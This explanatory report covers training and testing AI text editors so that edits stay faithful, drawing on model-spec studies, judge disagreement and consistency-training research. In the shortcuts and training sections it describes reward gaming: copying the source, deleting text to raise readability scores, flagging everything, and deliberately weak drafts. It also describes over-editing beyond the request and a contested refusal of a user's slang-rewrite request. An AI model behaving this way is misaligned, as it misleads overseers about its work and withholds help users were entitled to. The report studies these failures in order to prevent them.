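A model can flag doubts about an edit without stopping the work. The 2024 first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec included defaults to ask clarifying questions when necessary, be as helpful as possible without overstepping, and support the different needs of chat and of programs that use a model's output. A model with doubts has at least three options that fit these defaults.

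The model can make the edit and list the changes. For the drug-trial sentence, it might mention that it corrected "stoped" and kept "may" because the word shows that the benefit is uncertain. A list takes the user little time to read, which lowers *F* and so justifies flagging smaller risks. But a list of 100 changes will hide the one that matters unless the model lists changes to claims before changes to commas.

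An AI system can ask a question before starting, but this interrupts the user, so it makes sense only when the answer would change the result. "Who will read this summary?" is a good question about the drug trial, because investors, patients and researchers need different facts. Asking permission to replace "suggest" with "indicate" isn't worth the interruption.

The AI system can also offer two versions. If a researcher asks for a more confident sentence, one version could remove the clutter and keep "may lower", and the other could say the drug "lowers" relapse rates, with a note that this is a stronger claim. The researcher can then choose without explaining what "confident" meant. Two versions of a whole report would take too long to compare, so this option suits single sentences.

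None of these options works if the reply goes directly to a program that expects only the edited text. In that case, the model should keep the original wording when in doubt. A developer could avoid the problem by providing a separate field for notes, which the program can store until a person reads them.

### Many rounds of editing

Small losses add up over repeated edits. Suppose that each edit preserves 98 percent of what a document contained before it, and that the losses are independent of each other. The share that survives 20 edits is:

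> 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A checker that compared each draft with the previous one would report 98 percent every time, even though a third of the original content had gone. Comparing with the original would reveal the loss. Under the same assumptions, each edit would have to preserve 99.9 percent of the content to meet the standard Laban and colleagues set, a score of 98 after 20 edits. Real losses are less regular, since most of the damage in their tests came in sudden jumps. In either case, high scores between neighbouring drafts are poor evidence that the original content has survived.

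The same arithmetic applies to one long edit. If a model changes 50 sentences and each change has a 2 percent chance of being material, no single change reaches the 10 percent cutoff. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one change is material is about 64 percent. The model should also estimate the risk for the whole document, and mention it even when no single change reaches the cutoff.

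Comparing with the original can cause false alarms when users change their minds. If the user corrects 40 to 60 in the third round, a checker that still uses 40 will flag the change in every later round. Clause 5 deals with this by adding approved changes to the baseline. But a user who approves several small steps from "may lower" towards "lowers" may never have considered the full change. The model's approval requests should therefore show the proposed wording beside the original "may lower", not beside the last draft. This requires the system to store the original, which takes very little space for text.

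### How models read ambiguous rules

Several studies have tested how consistently models interpret written rules. None tested an editing rule on its own, but two found problems with OpenAI's rules on transforming text.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two good values, such as completing a task as instructed and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from 12 models, scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, and measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five models failed the check in 9.7 percent of the cases where they had disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of the cases where they had largely agreed. Zhang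 and colleagues conclude that many of the high-disagreement failures reveal contradictions or gaps in the Spec, because answers that varied so much should have included at least one that complied.

The judges did not read the Spec consistently either (kappa 0.42). One flagged 48 percent of the answers as breaches or unclear cases, and the other two flagged about 36 percent. One user asked the model to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge approved because the Spec let a model push back politely on a request that was not in the user's interests. Another called the refusal a breach because of the exception for transforming text that the user supplies. The requests were deliberately difficult, so ordinary ones would probably divide the judges less.

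Disagreement between models is also only indirect evidence about a document, since it can come from differences in training. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined the text itself in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. They divided the August 2026 edition of the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a model look for pairs that no single answer could satisfy. For each pair, the model had to describe a concrete situation and explain why nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, it reported 221, and the reviewers confirmed three. Most apparent contradictions disappear once a reader takes the exceptions and examples into account.

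Two of the five confirmed conflicts concern editing. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. Under one rule, the model should leave alone anything the user had not asked it to change, but under another, code should normally run. In the other conflict, a developer wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. One rule required the model to return the translation without comment, and another required it to point out false premises. Xie and colleagues reported the conflicts to OpenAI's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally. The illustrative rule above avoids both conflicts, but only because it gives the model no duty to repair the source or comment on it, which means a false sentence goes unflagged.

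Better wording can reduce disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five models whether real chatbot answers complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. The researchers then had software reword five rules, and measured disagreement among 12 ways of reading each one, most of them based on principles that courts use to interpret statutes. They measured it as entropy, which is 0 when all the readings give the same verdict. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, entropy fell from 0.413, about what one differing reading in 12 would produce, to 0.033.

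However, rewording a rule can change its meaning. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the revised rule required only that it "not promote or condone" them. An answer about gardening satisfies the revised rule but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

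They also kept the wording fixed and told the models how to interpret it, for example narrowly or broadly. This often reduced disagreement, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. Without guidance, the models tended to read rules broadly. If they read editing requests the same way, they could take "fix the grammar" as permission to rewrite. An editing rule should therefore tell the model to interpret requests for corrections narrowly.

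Detailed rules seem to work better than general principles. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to act as they say they will, found that general principles sounded reasonable but were too vague to constrain behaviour. It asked instead for specific criteria stating when the model should refuse. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) went much further, replacing paragraph-long definitions of harmful content with long documents of exceptions, worked examples and decision steps. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. In the most striking case, disagreement between two models about whether a user intended harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations.

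People had more trouble than models with such long documents. Three annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime, compared with 84 for three models reading the same text. When models still disagreed despite the detail, each often cited a different provision of the same document, and the choice of provision depended on how suspicious a reader was of the user.

Berlin and Swanda's drafting method could suit an editing rule, although they tested it only on harmful content. Models from different companies apply the draft to the same examples, and differences in their answers show where the draft is unclear. An AI system then proposes a clarification, which a person accepts or rejects. For example, if two models gave different answers on whether an editor may change "40 patients" to "about 40 patients", the developer would decide once and add the decision to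 the rule. This makes detailed rules easier to write, so by Kaplow's reasoning they are a better choice here than they were for human lawmakers.

### Who decides under an open standard?

Critics can reasonably object that Clause 3 gives the model too much power by letting it decide what matters to a reader. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls such freedom alignment discretion. The person or model applying the principles has to choose only when the relevant principles conflict or none of them favours either answer. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports two of the study's findings: this happens in a large share of the examples used in training, and annotators disagree even about some examples on which the principles are clear. A developer could therefore publish a good standard for editing while the habits of unknown annotators, or of the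 model itself, determined what counted as fabrication. The training of AI models, according to He and colleagues, has nothing comparable to the appeals and binding precedents that restrain judges.

A precise rule would not remove this discretion. Under "Change only spelling and grammar", the model still has to decide whether the commas around "who had chest pain" are a correction, and people are unlikely to check that decision because the rule makes it look mechanical. Clause 3 makes the discretion visible, and the fixed prohibitions and the instruction to keep the original wording when in doubt limit it.

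Published decisions could further limit the model's discretion. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing a model's principles with human decisions on a diverse set of cases, much as earlier judgments guide a court. For editing, each case could consist of a source, an edit, the request, the reader and a verdict with reasons. Borderline cases would be the most useful. The model would still have to use judgment when a new case fell between old ones, but users could challenge its verdict by pointing to a similar case.

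Users can also review the model's edits and overrule them, provided they know what it changed. If the model lists its own changes, it may omit one that it fails to recognise as material. The system should therefore generate the full list with an ordinary word-by-word comparison and use the model only to rank the entries.

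## How could a model be trained to apply the rule consistently?

A developer could train a model on edits that people have judged under the rule, reward it for edits that follow the rule, and teach it to ignore details that shouldn't affect its verdict. Researchers have tested each of these methods, but apparently nobody has trained a model on the exact line between editing and fabrication. The closest experiments taught models to make small repairs to code and to tone down rude arguments. The design below is a proposal, and results from other tasks can only suggest how well it would work.

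### What consistency means

A consistent model gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. A developer can test this in four ways.

| What changes | Example | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model judges the same edit again | Stay the same |
| The wording of the request | "Fix the spelling" becomes "Correct any spelling mistakes" | Stay the same |
| The author or political side | A charity replaces a drug company as the author | Stay the same |
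| The edit gets worse | An edit that already says "lowers" also drops the chest pain | Become no milder |

A model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same case even with the randomness in its output switched off. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 50 questions, ten times per question, under this setting. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4 percent of the questions. All the disagreement came from ten questions, on which two runs differed about a third of the time. An editing model would probably also be inconsistent mainly on borderline cases. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that it took 11 votes on average to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of 50. A system could run that many votes on a doubtful change to a medical warning, but running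 them on every comma would take too much computation.

*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models for self-consistency, expresses the second and third tests as an equation:

> *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input, *g* changes something irrelevant about it, and *f* is the model's answer. The developer should subtract the variation between identical runs, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. If two runs disagree 6 percent of the time when the wording is the same and 10 percent of the time when it differs, the rewording accounts for 4 percentage points.

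These comparisons have to use individual verdicts, because totals can hide the changes. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. The share of prompts where the outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge was told to prioritise accuracy than when it was given the same instructions again. The overall score barely moved, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

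*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) offers a measure for the last test. It gives a judge some evidence and two claims, one that fits the evidence and one that is too strong:

> violation rate = pairs where the stronger claim scores at least as high ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as a violation because it gives no reason to prefer the accurate claim. This is too strict for a model that can output only "allowed" or "forbidden", since an edit with one distortion and an edit with two may both deserve "forbidden". For such a model, only a milder verdict on the worse edit should count as a violation.

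*RadSEM* (2026) extends the idea to five versions of a radiology report with increasingly serious errors. The researchers swapped synonyms into every version, including the harmless first one, so that a measure could not pass just by detecting new words.

A model that approved every edit would pass all four tests but be useless, because consistent verdicts can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people. An editing model also has to change its verdict when something relevant changes. The next table shows two edits of the drug-trial sentence under each of two requests.

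| Request | Only "stoped" becomes "stopped" | "lower" becomes "raise" |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the spelling | Right | Wrong |
| Reverse the claim for a debate | Wrong | Right |

A model that ignores either the request or the edit gets exactly two of the four verdicts right. *Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test with arithmetic rules. Training a small model raised its accuracy on unfamiliar rules from 38 to 57 percent, but the trained model got all four answers right in fewer than 10 percent of the groups. Accuracy on individual answers can therefore make a model look much better at following rules than it is.

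### Building the examples

The training data should consist largely of minimal pairs. For example, one edit could change "may lower" to "might lower" and another could change it to "will lower". Both edits replace one word, but only the second turns a possibility into a prediction. The pairs should cover changes in strength, omissions, numbers, reversals, inventions and shifts of emphasis, because a model that learns to preserve numbers won't necessarily learn to preserve the uncertainty in "may".

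If most harmful edits in the data change one word and most harmless ones change many, the model can learn to count changed words instead of comparing meanings. Frias's two-by-two design avoids this by including light and heavy rewording for both faithful and unfaithful edits. The developer can check the balance by predicting the verdicts from word overlap alone, which should give an AUROC close to 0.5 for each kind of change. Several people should write the examples, since Frias's correction for word overlap worked on one author's examples but failed on another's.

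For some requests, a program can generate examples with known answers. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted small bugs into working Python functions, so the ideal repair was to undo them. A developer could do the same with prose by adding misspellings to a clean text and asking the model to fix the spelling. Apart from misspellings the model missed, any difference between its output and the clean text would be an unrequested change. This doesn't work for "make this read better", because that request has many good answers.

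Existing collections of revisions could supply more natural examples. IteraTeR, for example, contains 172,692 human edits to Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and news stories, each labeled as changing the meaning or not. But the writers could change their minds as they revised, so an edit that changes the meaning isn't necessarily a mistake.

The data set does not need to be huge. Six kinds of change, four combinations of meaning and wording, and 200 source sentences would give 4,800 examples, slightly more than the 4,141 that Zhu and colleagues trained on.

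### Learning from divided labels

Suppose that three of ten annotators think an edit changes the meaning. A majority label would record it as harmless, whereas a soft label records the share, 0.3. The usual training formula handles both:

> loss = −[*s* × ln *q* + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *q*)]

Here *s* is the label and *q* is the probability the model gives to "changed". Training reduces the loss, which is smallest when *q* equals *s*, so the model learns to answer 0.3 from the soft label and 0 from the majority label. With the cutoff of 0.1 suggested earlier for a business report, a model trained on the soft label would warn the user about the edit, while one trained on the majority label would not.

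*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels in entailment tasks, where even experts often disagree. The share of annotators who choose a label can be imprecise when there are few annotators. With *n* annotators, the standard error of a share *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *n*). For a share of 0.3, that is about 0.20 with five annotators and 0.05 with 100. A developer could use a few annotators for most edits and many more for borderline ones.

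A developer can present the same shares to the model in different ways. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with repeated examples that each carry one annotator's label. A model can also predict each person's answer. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, included tasks for predicting both the shares and individual annotators' labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model could predict individual answers effectively from examples of each person's labels, and that combining those predictions gave competitive estimates of the shares.

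The law students' average score hid the split between lenient and strict readers. Predicting each student's judgment separately would have preserved it. A model that had learned both patterns could predict that strict readers would reject a clause. The developer would still have to decide whose reading counts, but could do so openly instead of leaving the choice to whoever happened to label the data.

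Developers should correct annotators' mistakes before turning their votes into soft labels. An annotator who failed to notice that the chest pain was missing, for example, made an error rather than interpreting the rule differently. Changed numbers and altered quotations don't need a vote, because a program can detect them and the illustrative rule forbids them unless the user asked for them. For the remaining edits, annotators should name the clause that decided the case and mark the relevant words. A model trained on version 3 with only the label "forbidden" might associate the label with the new verb "show", when the missing "may" matters at least as much.

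### Teaching the model to reason from the rule

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach a model the text of a rule and how to apply it. The researchers put the relevant safety rules in the instructions of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They collected its reasoning and answers, then filtered out poor ones using another model that had been given the rules. Next, they removed the rules from the instructions and trained the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall the rules by itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates different answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely.

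An editing example might contain this reasoning: "The user wants smoother prose. The source text is 'may lower', so the benefit is uncertain. Under Clause 3, I must preserve how certain each claim is, so I should keep 'may'."

OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The tests concerned safety, where a model usually has to decide whether to answer, while a model editing text has to make many smaller decisions in a single reply.

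A model that has memorised a rule may need retraining when the rule changes. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead kept the rules in the instructions and trained models to apply them. The models write a draft, criticise it against the rules, and then revise or keep it. Each training example used a random selection from 125 principles, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way, so the models couldn't memorise one list.

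The five trained models were tested on principles they had not seen in training. An AI judge preferred their answers to those of the same models with ordinary instructions in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons, and to those of untrained models with detailed instructions to criticise and revise their drafts in 66.8 to 86.9 percent. These figures measure the judge's preferences, not how often the preferred answer obeyed every principle. Even so, the method suits editing because the rules vary, and a publisher may forbid any change to quotations while a novelist allows it.

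A model rewarded for improving its draft could write a bad draft on purpose and then fix it, so Bell and colleagues also rewarded drafts that were at least as good as the original model's. An editing system would need the same protection, along with many examples in which the right decision is to leave the draft alone. Two-thirds of the examples that taught Bell and colleagues' models the format called for a revision, and a similar mix could teach an editing system to keep rewriting text that was already faithful.

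*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how a developer can combine these stages. The researchers first trained a model on documents describing its rules, then on answers it had written after considering the rules. In the last stage, a judge checked each new answer against the rules, but the reward didn't depend on the model's reasoning. Developers training an editing system should also leave the reasoning out of the reward, since rewarding it could teach the model to write explanations that score well regardless of what edits it makes.

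### Rewarding faithful edits

The code experiments by Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that training can teach restraint. They tested leading models on 400 functions with small bugs and found that many rewrote far more than necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to fix a bug that needed a change to only one line. Its repair passed the same tests as the one-line fix.

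The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in four ways. The table shows how often it fixed bugs of the kinds it had trained on and of new kinds. "Excess change" is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the known repair, both as a share of the code's length.

| Training method | Familiar bugs fixed | New bugs fixed | Excess change on new bugs | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
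| Imitate the known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | Down 14.9 points |
| Imitate its own smallest successful repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | Down 6.9 points |
| Prefer its smallest successful repairs to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | Down 4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | Up 0.6 points |

Imitation seemed to work best until the kind of bug changed. The model had learned to undo particular errors, but not to change as little as possible in general. An editing model trained to imitate corrected sentences could fail in the same way. It could learn never to replace "may" with "will" but still replace "some" with "most".

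During reinforcement learning, a repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. A successful repair scored 0.1 minus its excess change, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failed one. The reduction in excess change also carried over to real bugs in another programming language, Java, where the small model's excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. Its success rate there stayed low, at about 7 percent.

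This reward would suit spelling corrections, where any extra change is a fault. It would be wrong for requests to improve style, because it would penalise faithful rewordings such as version 2. Prose also has no equivalent of the tests that show whether a program still works.

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to make online arguments less hostile and easier to understand. An edit passed if it kept the sentence similar to the original, kept it fluent, and followed a pattern of additions and deletions typical of human editors. The share of edits that passed rose from 54 to 67 percent.

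The experiment also tested a reward without those checks, based only on how appropriate the argument sounded. The share of arguments that a classifier considered appropriate rose from 40 to 90 percent, but similarity to the source, measured by BERTScore, fell from 0.71 to 0.33. With all the checks in place, similarity was 0.74, but only 42 percent of the arguments counted as appropriate. Some of the lost similarity was probably necessary, since an argument that consists mostly of insults can't become polite without changing.

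Ziegenbein and colleagues' measure of meaning is the weak point. An edit passed if its embedding similarity to the original sentence was above 0.676, but an edit that reversed the sentence's meaning by changing one word would usually score far higher. Human raters gave the trained model 4.41 out of 5 for similarity, only slightly more than the 4.29 it received before training.

A rubric could replace the similarity cutoff. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that combines several weighted criteria, and treats a single checkable answer as a special case. For editing, a program could check the numbers and quotations, and an AI judge could answer questions such as "Is this claim as certain as it was in the source?" and "Does this claim mislead because the edit left out a fact?" *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites research in which combining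 checkable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone. Specific questions also seem safer than an overall grade. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that AI judges often gave one answer a higher score but preferred the other in a direct comparison.

### Training the model to ignore irrelevant details

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. In the simplest version, the model answers a plain request, and the developer then trains it to give that same answer when the cue is added. For example, the model should return the same edited text whether the user writes "Fix the spelling" or "Fix the spelling. I'm certain this drug works."

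Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. They trained some models to match their earlier answers and others to match their earlier internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. The two methods worked about equally well. After training to match activations, the small model Gemma 2 2B resisted the suggestion on 64 percent of questions, up from 49 percent.

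However, a model can learn to ignore too much. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four such methods on two small models in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. In most cases, suggestions of the correct answer lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as suggestions of a wrong one. The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. One method removed 82 percent of the harmful influence when the suggestion came before the answer options, as it had in training, but only 17 percent when it came after them.

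An editor with the same fault might ignore a user who writes "The trial had 60 patients, so correct the 40." The training data should therefore mix irrelevant remarks with instructions that ought to change the edit, and vary where both appear in the request. Gupta and colleagues tried something similar by making the target answer depend on whether the suggestion was correct, and this mostly weakened the training. Editing may be easier, because a remark about confidence is plainly different from an instruction to correct a number, whereas their models had to know the answer to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

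Consistency training can also reinforce a bad habit. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to models that had been deliberately made to misbehave. Only 25 percent of the runs on models that agreed too readily with users reduced the fault. In a separate comparison, the fault rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in basic versions of the models but hardly changed in versions further trained to follow instructions. If an editor already turns "may lower" into "lowers" on plain requests, consistency training would teach it to do so on every request. The developer should therefore teach the model to edit faithfully before consistency training, and test it again afterwards.

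Swapping political sides needs a slightly different method, because two opposing texts shouldn't receive identical edits. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. They rewarded Qwen3-14B for balanced framing and useful answers. Its score for consistent framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. The best of the other models had scored 47.4 and 87.6 percent.

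These requests were for new writing, but the method could address the political shifts that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in edited posts. A developer could pair a post supporting gun control with an equally forceful post opposing it and penalise the model for softening one more than the other.

### Checking the edit before returning it

A trained model will still make mistakes, so the system should check each edit before the user sees it. It could work in this order:

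1. The model edits the text.
2. A program lists every difference from the user's original, including deletions.
3. The model checks each difference against the request and the rule, and quotes the source words that support any claim it has altered.
4. The model restores the original wording where a change fails, or tells the user if the task required the change.
5. The model compares the finished text with the original as a whole.

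The third step is easier if the model proposes edits that users can accept or reject separately, as Ziegenbein and colleagues trained theirs to do. But some changes need to be accepted or rejected together. If an editor moves the mention of chest pain to another paragraph, the program may list the move as a deletion and an addition, and a user who accepts only the deletion will lose the fact.

The final comparison is meant to catch small changes that add up. When Ziegenbein and colleagues put arguments through 11 rounds of editing, the share of individual edits that passed the similarity check fell by only 0.07, but the whole argument's similarity to the original fell by 0.24. People still ranked the eleventh version best for overall quality 82 percent of the time. A developer who rewarded an editing model only for pleasing readers would therefore encourage this drift.

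Some improvement is possible without training. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess change across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the models fixed slightly more bugs. A trained editor should have to beat the same model given only an instruction like this, to show that the training helped.

### Shortcuts that training could reward

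The easiest way to preserve a text's meaning is to return it unchanged. Whether this pays depends on how the developer combines the rewards.

| What the model returns | Task done | Meaning kept | Average of the two | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source, unchanged | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smooth prose with a reversed claim | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A smooth and faithful edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

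Averaging the two scores gives a model half marks for copying the source, while multiplying them gives it zero. Phan and colleagues likewise multiplied balance by helpfulness, because a model rewarded only for balance can hedge everything or refuse to answer. Some texts need no correction, so the task score has to give full marks for leaving those alone.

Models can also learn to delete text as a shortcut. *RLDE* (2026), a paper on training models to edit documents in several passes, warns about rewarding a high Flesch Reading Ease score, which favours short words and sentences. The model soon learns to raise the score by cutting words and clauses, which destroys the meaning. It would be likely to cut the chest pain clause, for example.

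A model could also avoid misses by flagging everything. Irpan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist disguised harmful requests. The success rate of these attacks fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent in one test, but the model also became noticeably worse at answering harmless requests that looked dangerous. An editor's reward therefore has to penalize false alarms.

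Minimal pairs can cause false alarms even with that penalty. Half of the edits in such data are harmful, while in everyday use the figure might be one in 100. If the two kinds of edit otherwise look the same as in training, the developer can correct the model's estimate:

> odds in use = odds in training × (1 ÷ 99)

If the model rates an edit as 90 percent likely to be harmful, the odds of harm are 9 to 1 in training but 9 to 99 in use, a probability of about 8 percent. The model should flag that edit in a leaflet for patients, where the suggested cutoff was 1 percent, but not in a business report, where it was 10 percent. Without the correction, it would flag far too many edits in both.

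Errors that the editor and the judge share are harder to detect. If a judge accepts "lowers" as a paraphrase of "may lower", reinforcement learning will make that edit more common, because it earns full marks and often reads better. The judge's error rate before training will therefore understate how often it accepts such edits afterward. Phan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 to measure the results, which would reveal some weaknesses that only one judge has. Two judges can still share a weakness, so people should also examine a random sample of the edits that both approve.

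Finally, the model may learn how strict one group of annotators was and apply that standard to everyone. Lawyers, for example, might flag a change from "automobile" to "vehicle" that most readers would accept. To detect this, the developer can have a new group label the test edits, then compare the model's labels with each group's. If the model matches the original group much better than the new one, it has probably learned that group's habits in addition to the rule.

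### Testing on new authors

The test should use source texts and edits by people who neither contributed to the training data nor saw it. It should also include at least one kind of change that is absent from training. Without that precaution, Zhu and colleagues would have concluded that imitation was the best method.

For each kind of change, the test needs harmful and harmless edits of about the same size. The examples below assume the user asked the model to make the text read better.

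| Kind of change | Harmful edit | Harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | "may lower" becomes "will lower" | "may lower" becomes "might lower" |
| Omission | The only mention of chest pain disappears | A repeated mention of it disappears |
| Number | "the 40 patients" becomes "the 400 patients" | "of the 40 patients" becomes "among the 40 patients" |
| Reversal | "lower" becomes "raise" | "lower" becomes "reduce" |
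| Invention | An endorsement appears that nobody gave | "suggest the drug" becomes "suggest that the drug" |
| Emphasis | "two of the 40" becomes "only two of the 40" | "two of the 40 patients" becomes "two patients out of the 40" |

Approving an edit in the middle column is a miss, and flagging one in the last column is a false alarm. The developer should report both rates for every row, because an overall rate depends on how common each type of edit is. Suppose a model misses half of the harmful omissions but catches every other harmful edit. Its overall miss rate is 5 percent if omissions make up a tenth of the harmful edits, and 25 percent if they make up half.

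Each rate must be estimated from enough examples. If the true miss rate is about 10 percent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 harmful edits of that kind. A model that misses none of 60 such edits could still have a true miss rate of about 5 percent. These figures assume independent examples, so 140 edits by 70 authors give a more reliable estimate than 140 by two.

Where the new annotators disagree, the test can compare the model's probability with the share of annotators who saw a change, and should not treat the majority's answer as correct. It can count misses and false alarms only for edits on which nearly everyone agrees. Otherwise the model would be penalized for giving intermediate probabilities to edits that people disagree about.

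The developer can also get the consistency scores from the same edits by running each one several times, rewording the request, swapping the author or political side, and adding a second distortion to the harmful edits. The crossed test from the drug-trial example shows whether the model's responses still depend on what the user asked. The developer should also test a model that approves everything, one that flags everything, and an untrained model with the rule in its instructions, to show how much of the result comes from training.

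The model should edit new texts as well as judge prepared edits. Reviewers who don't know which system produced each version can then check whether the edit did what the user asked and whether any claim changed. Some of these texts should go through 20 rounds of editing, so that reviewers can compare the last version with the first.
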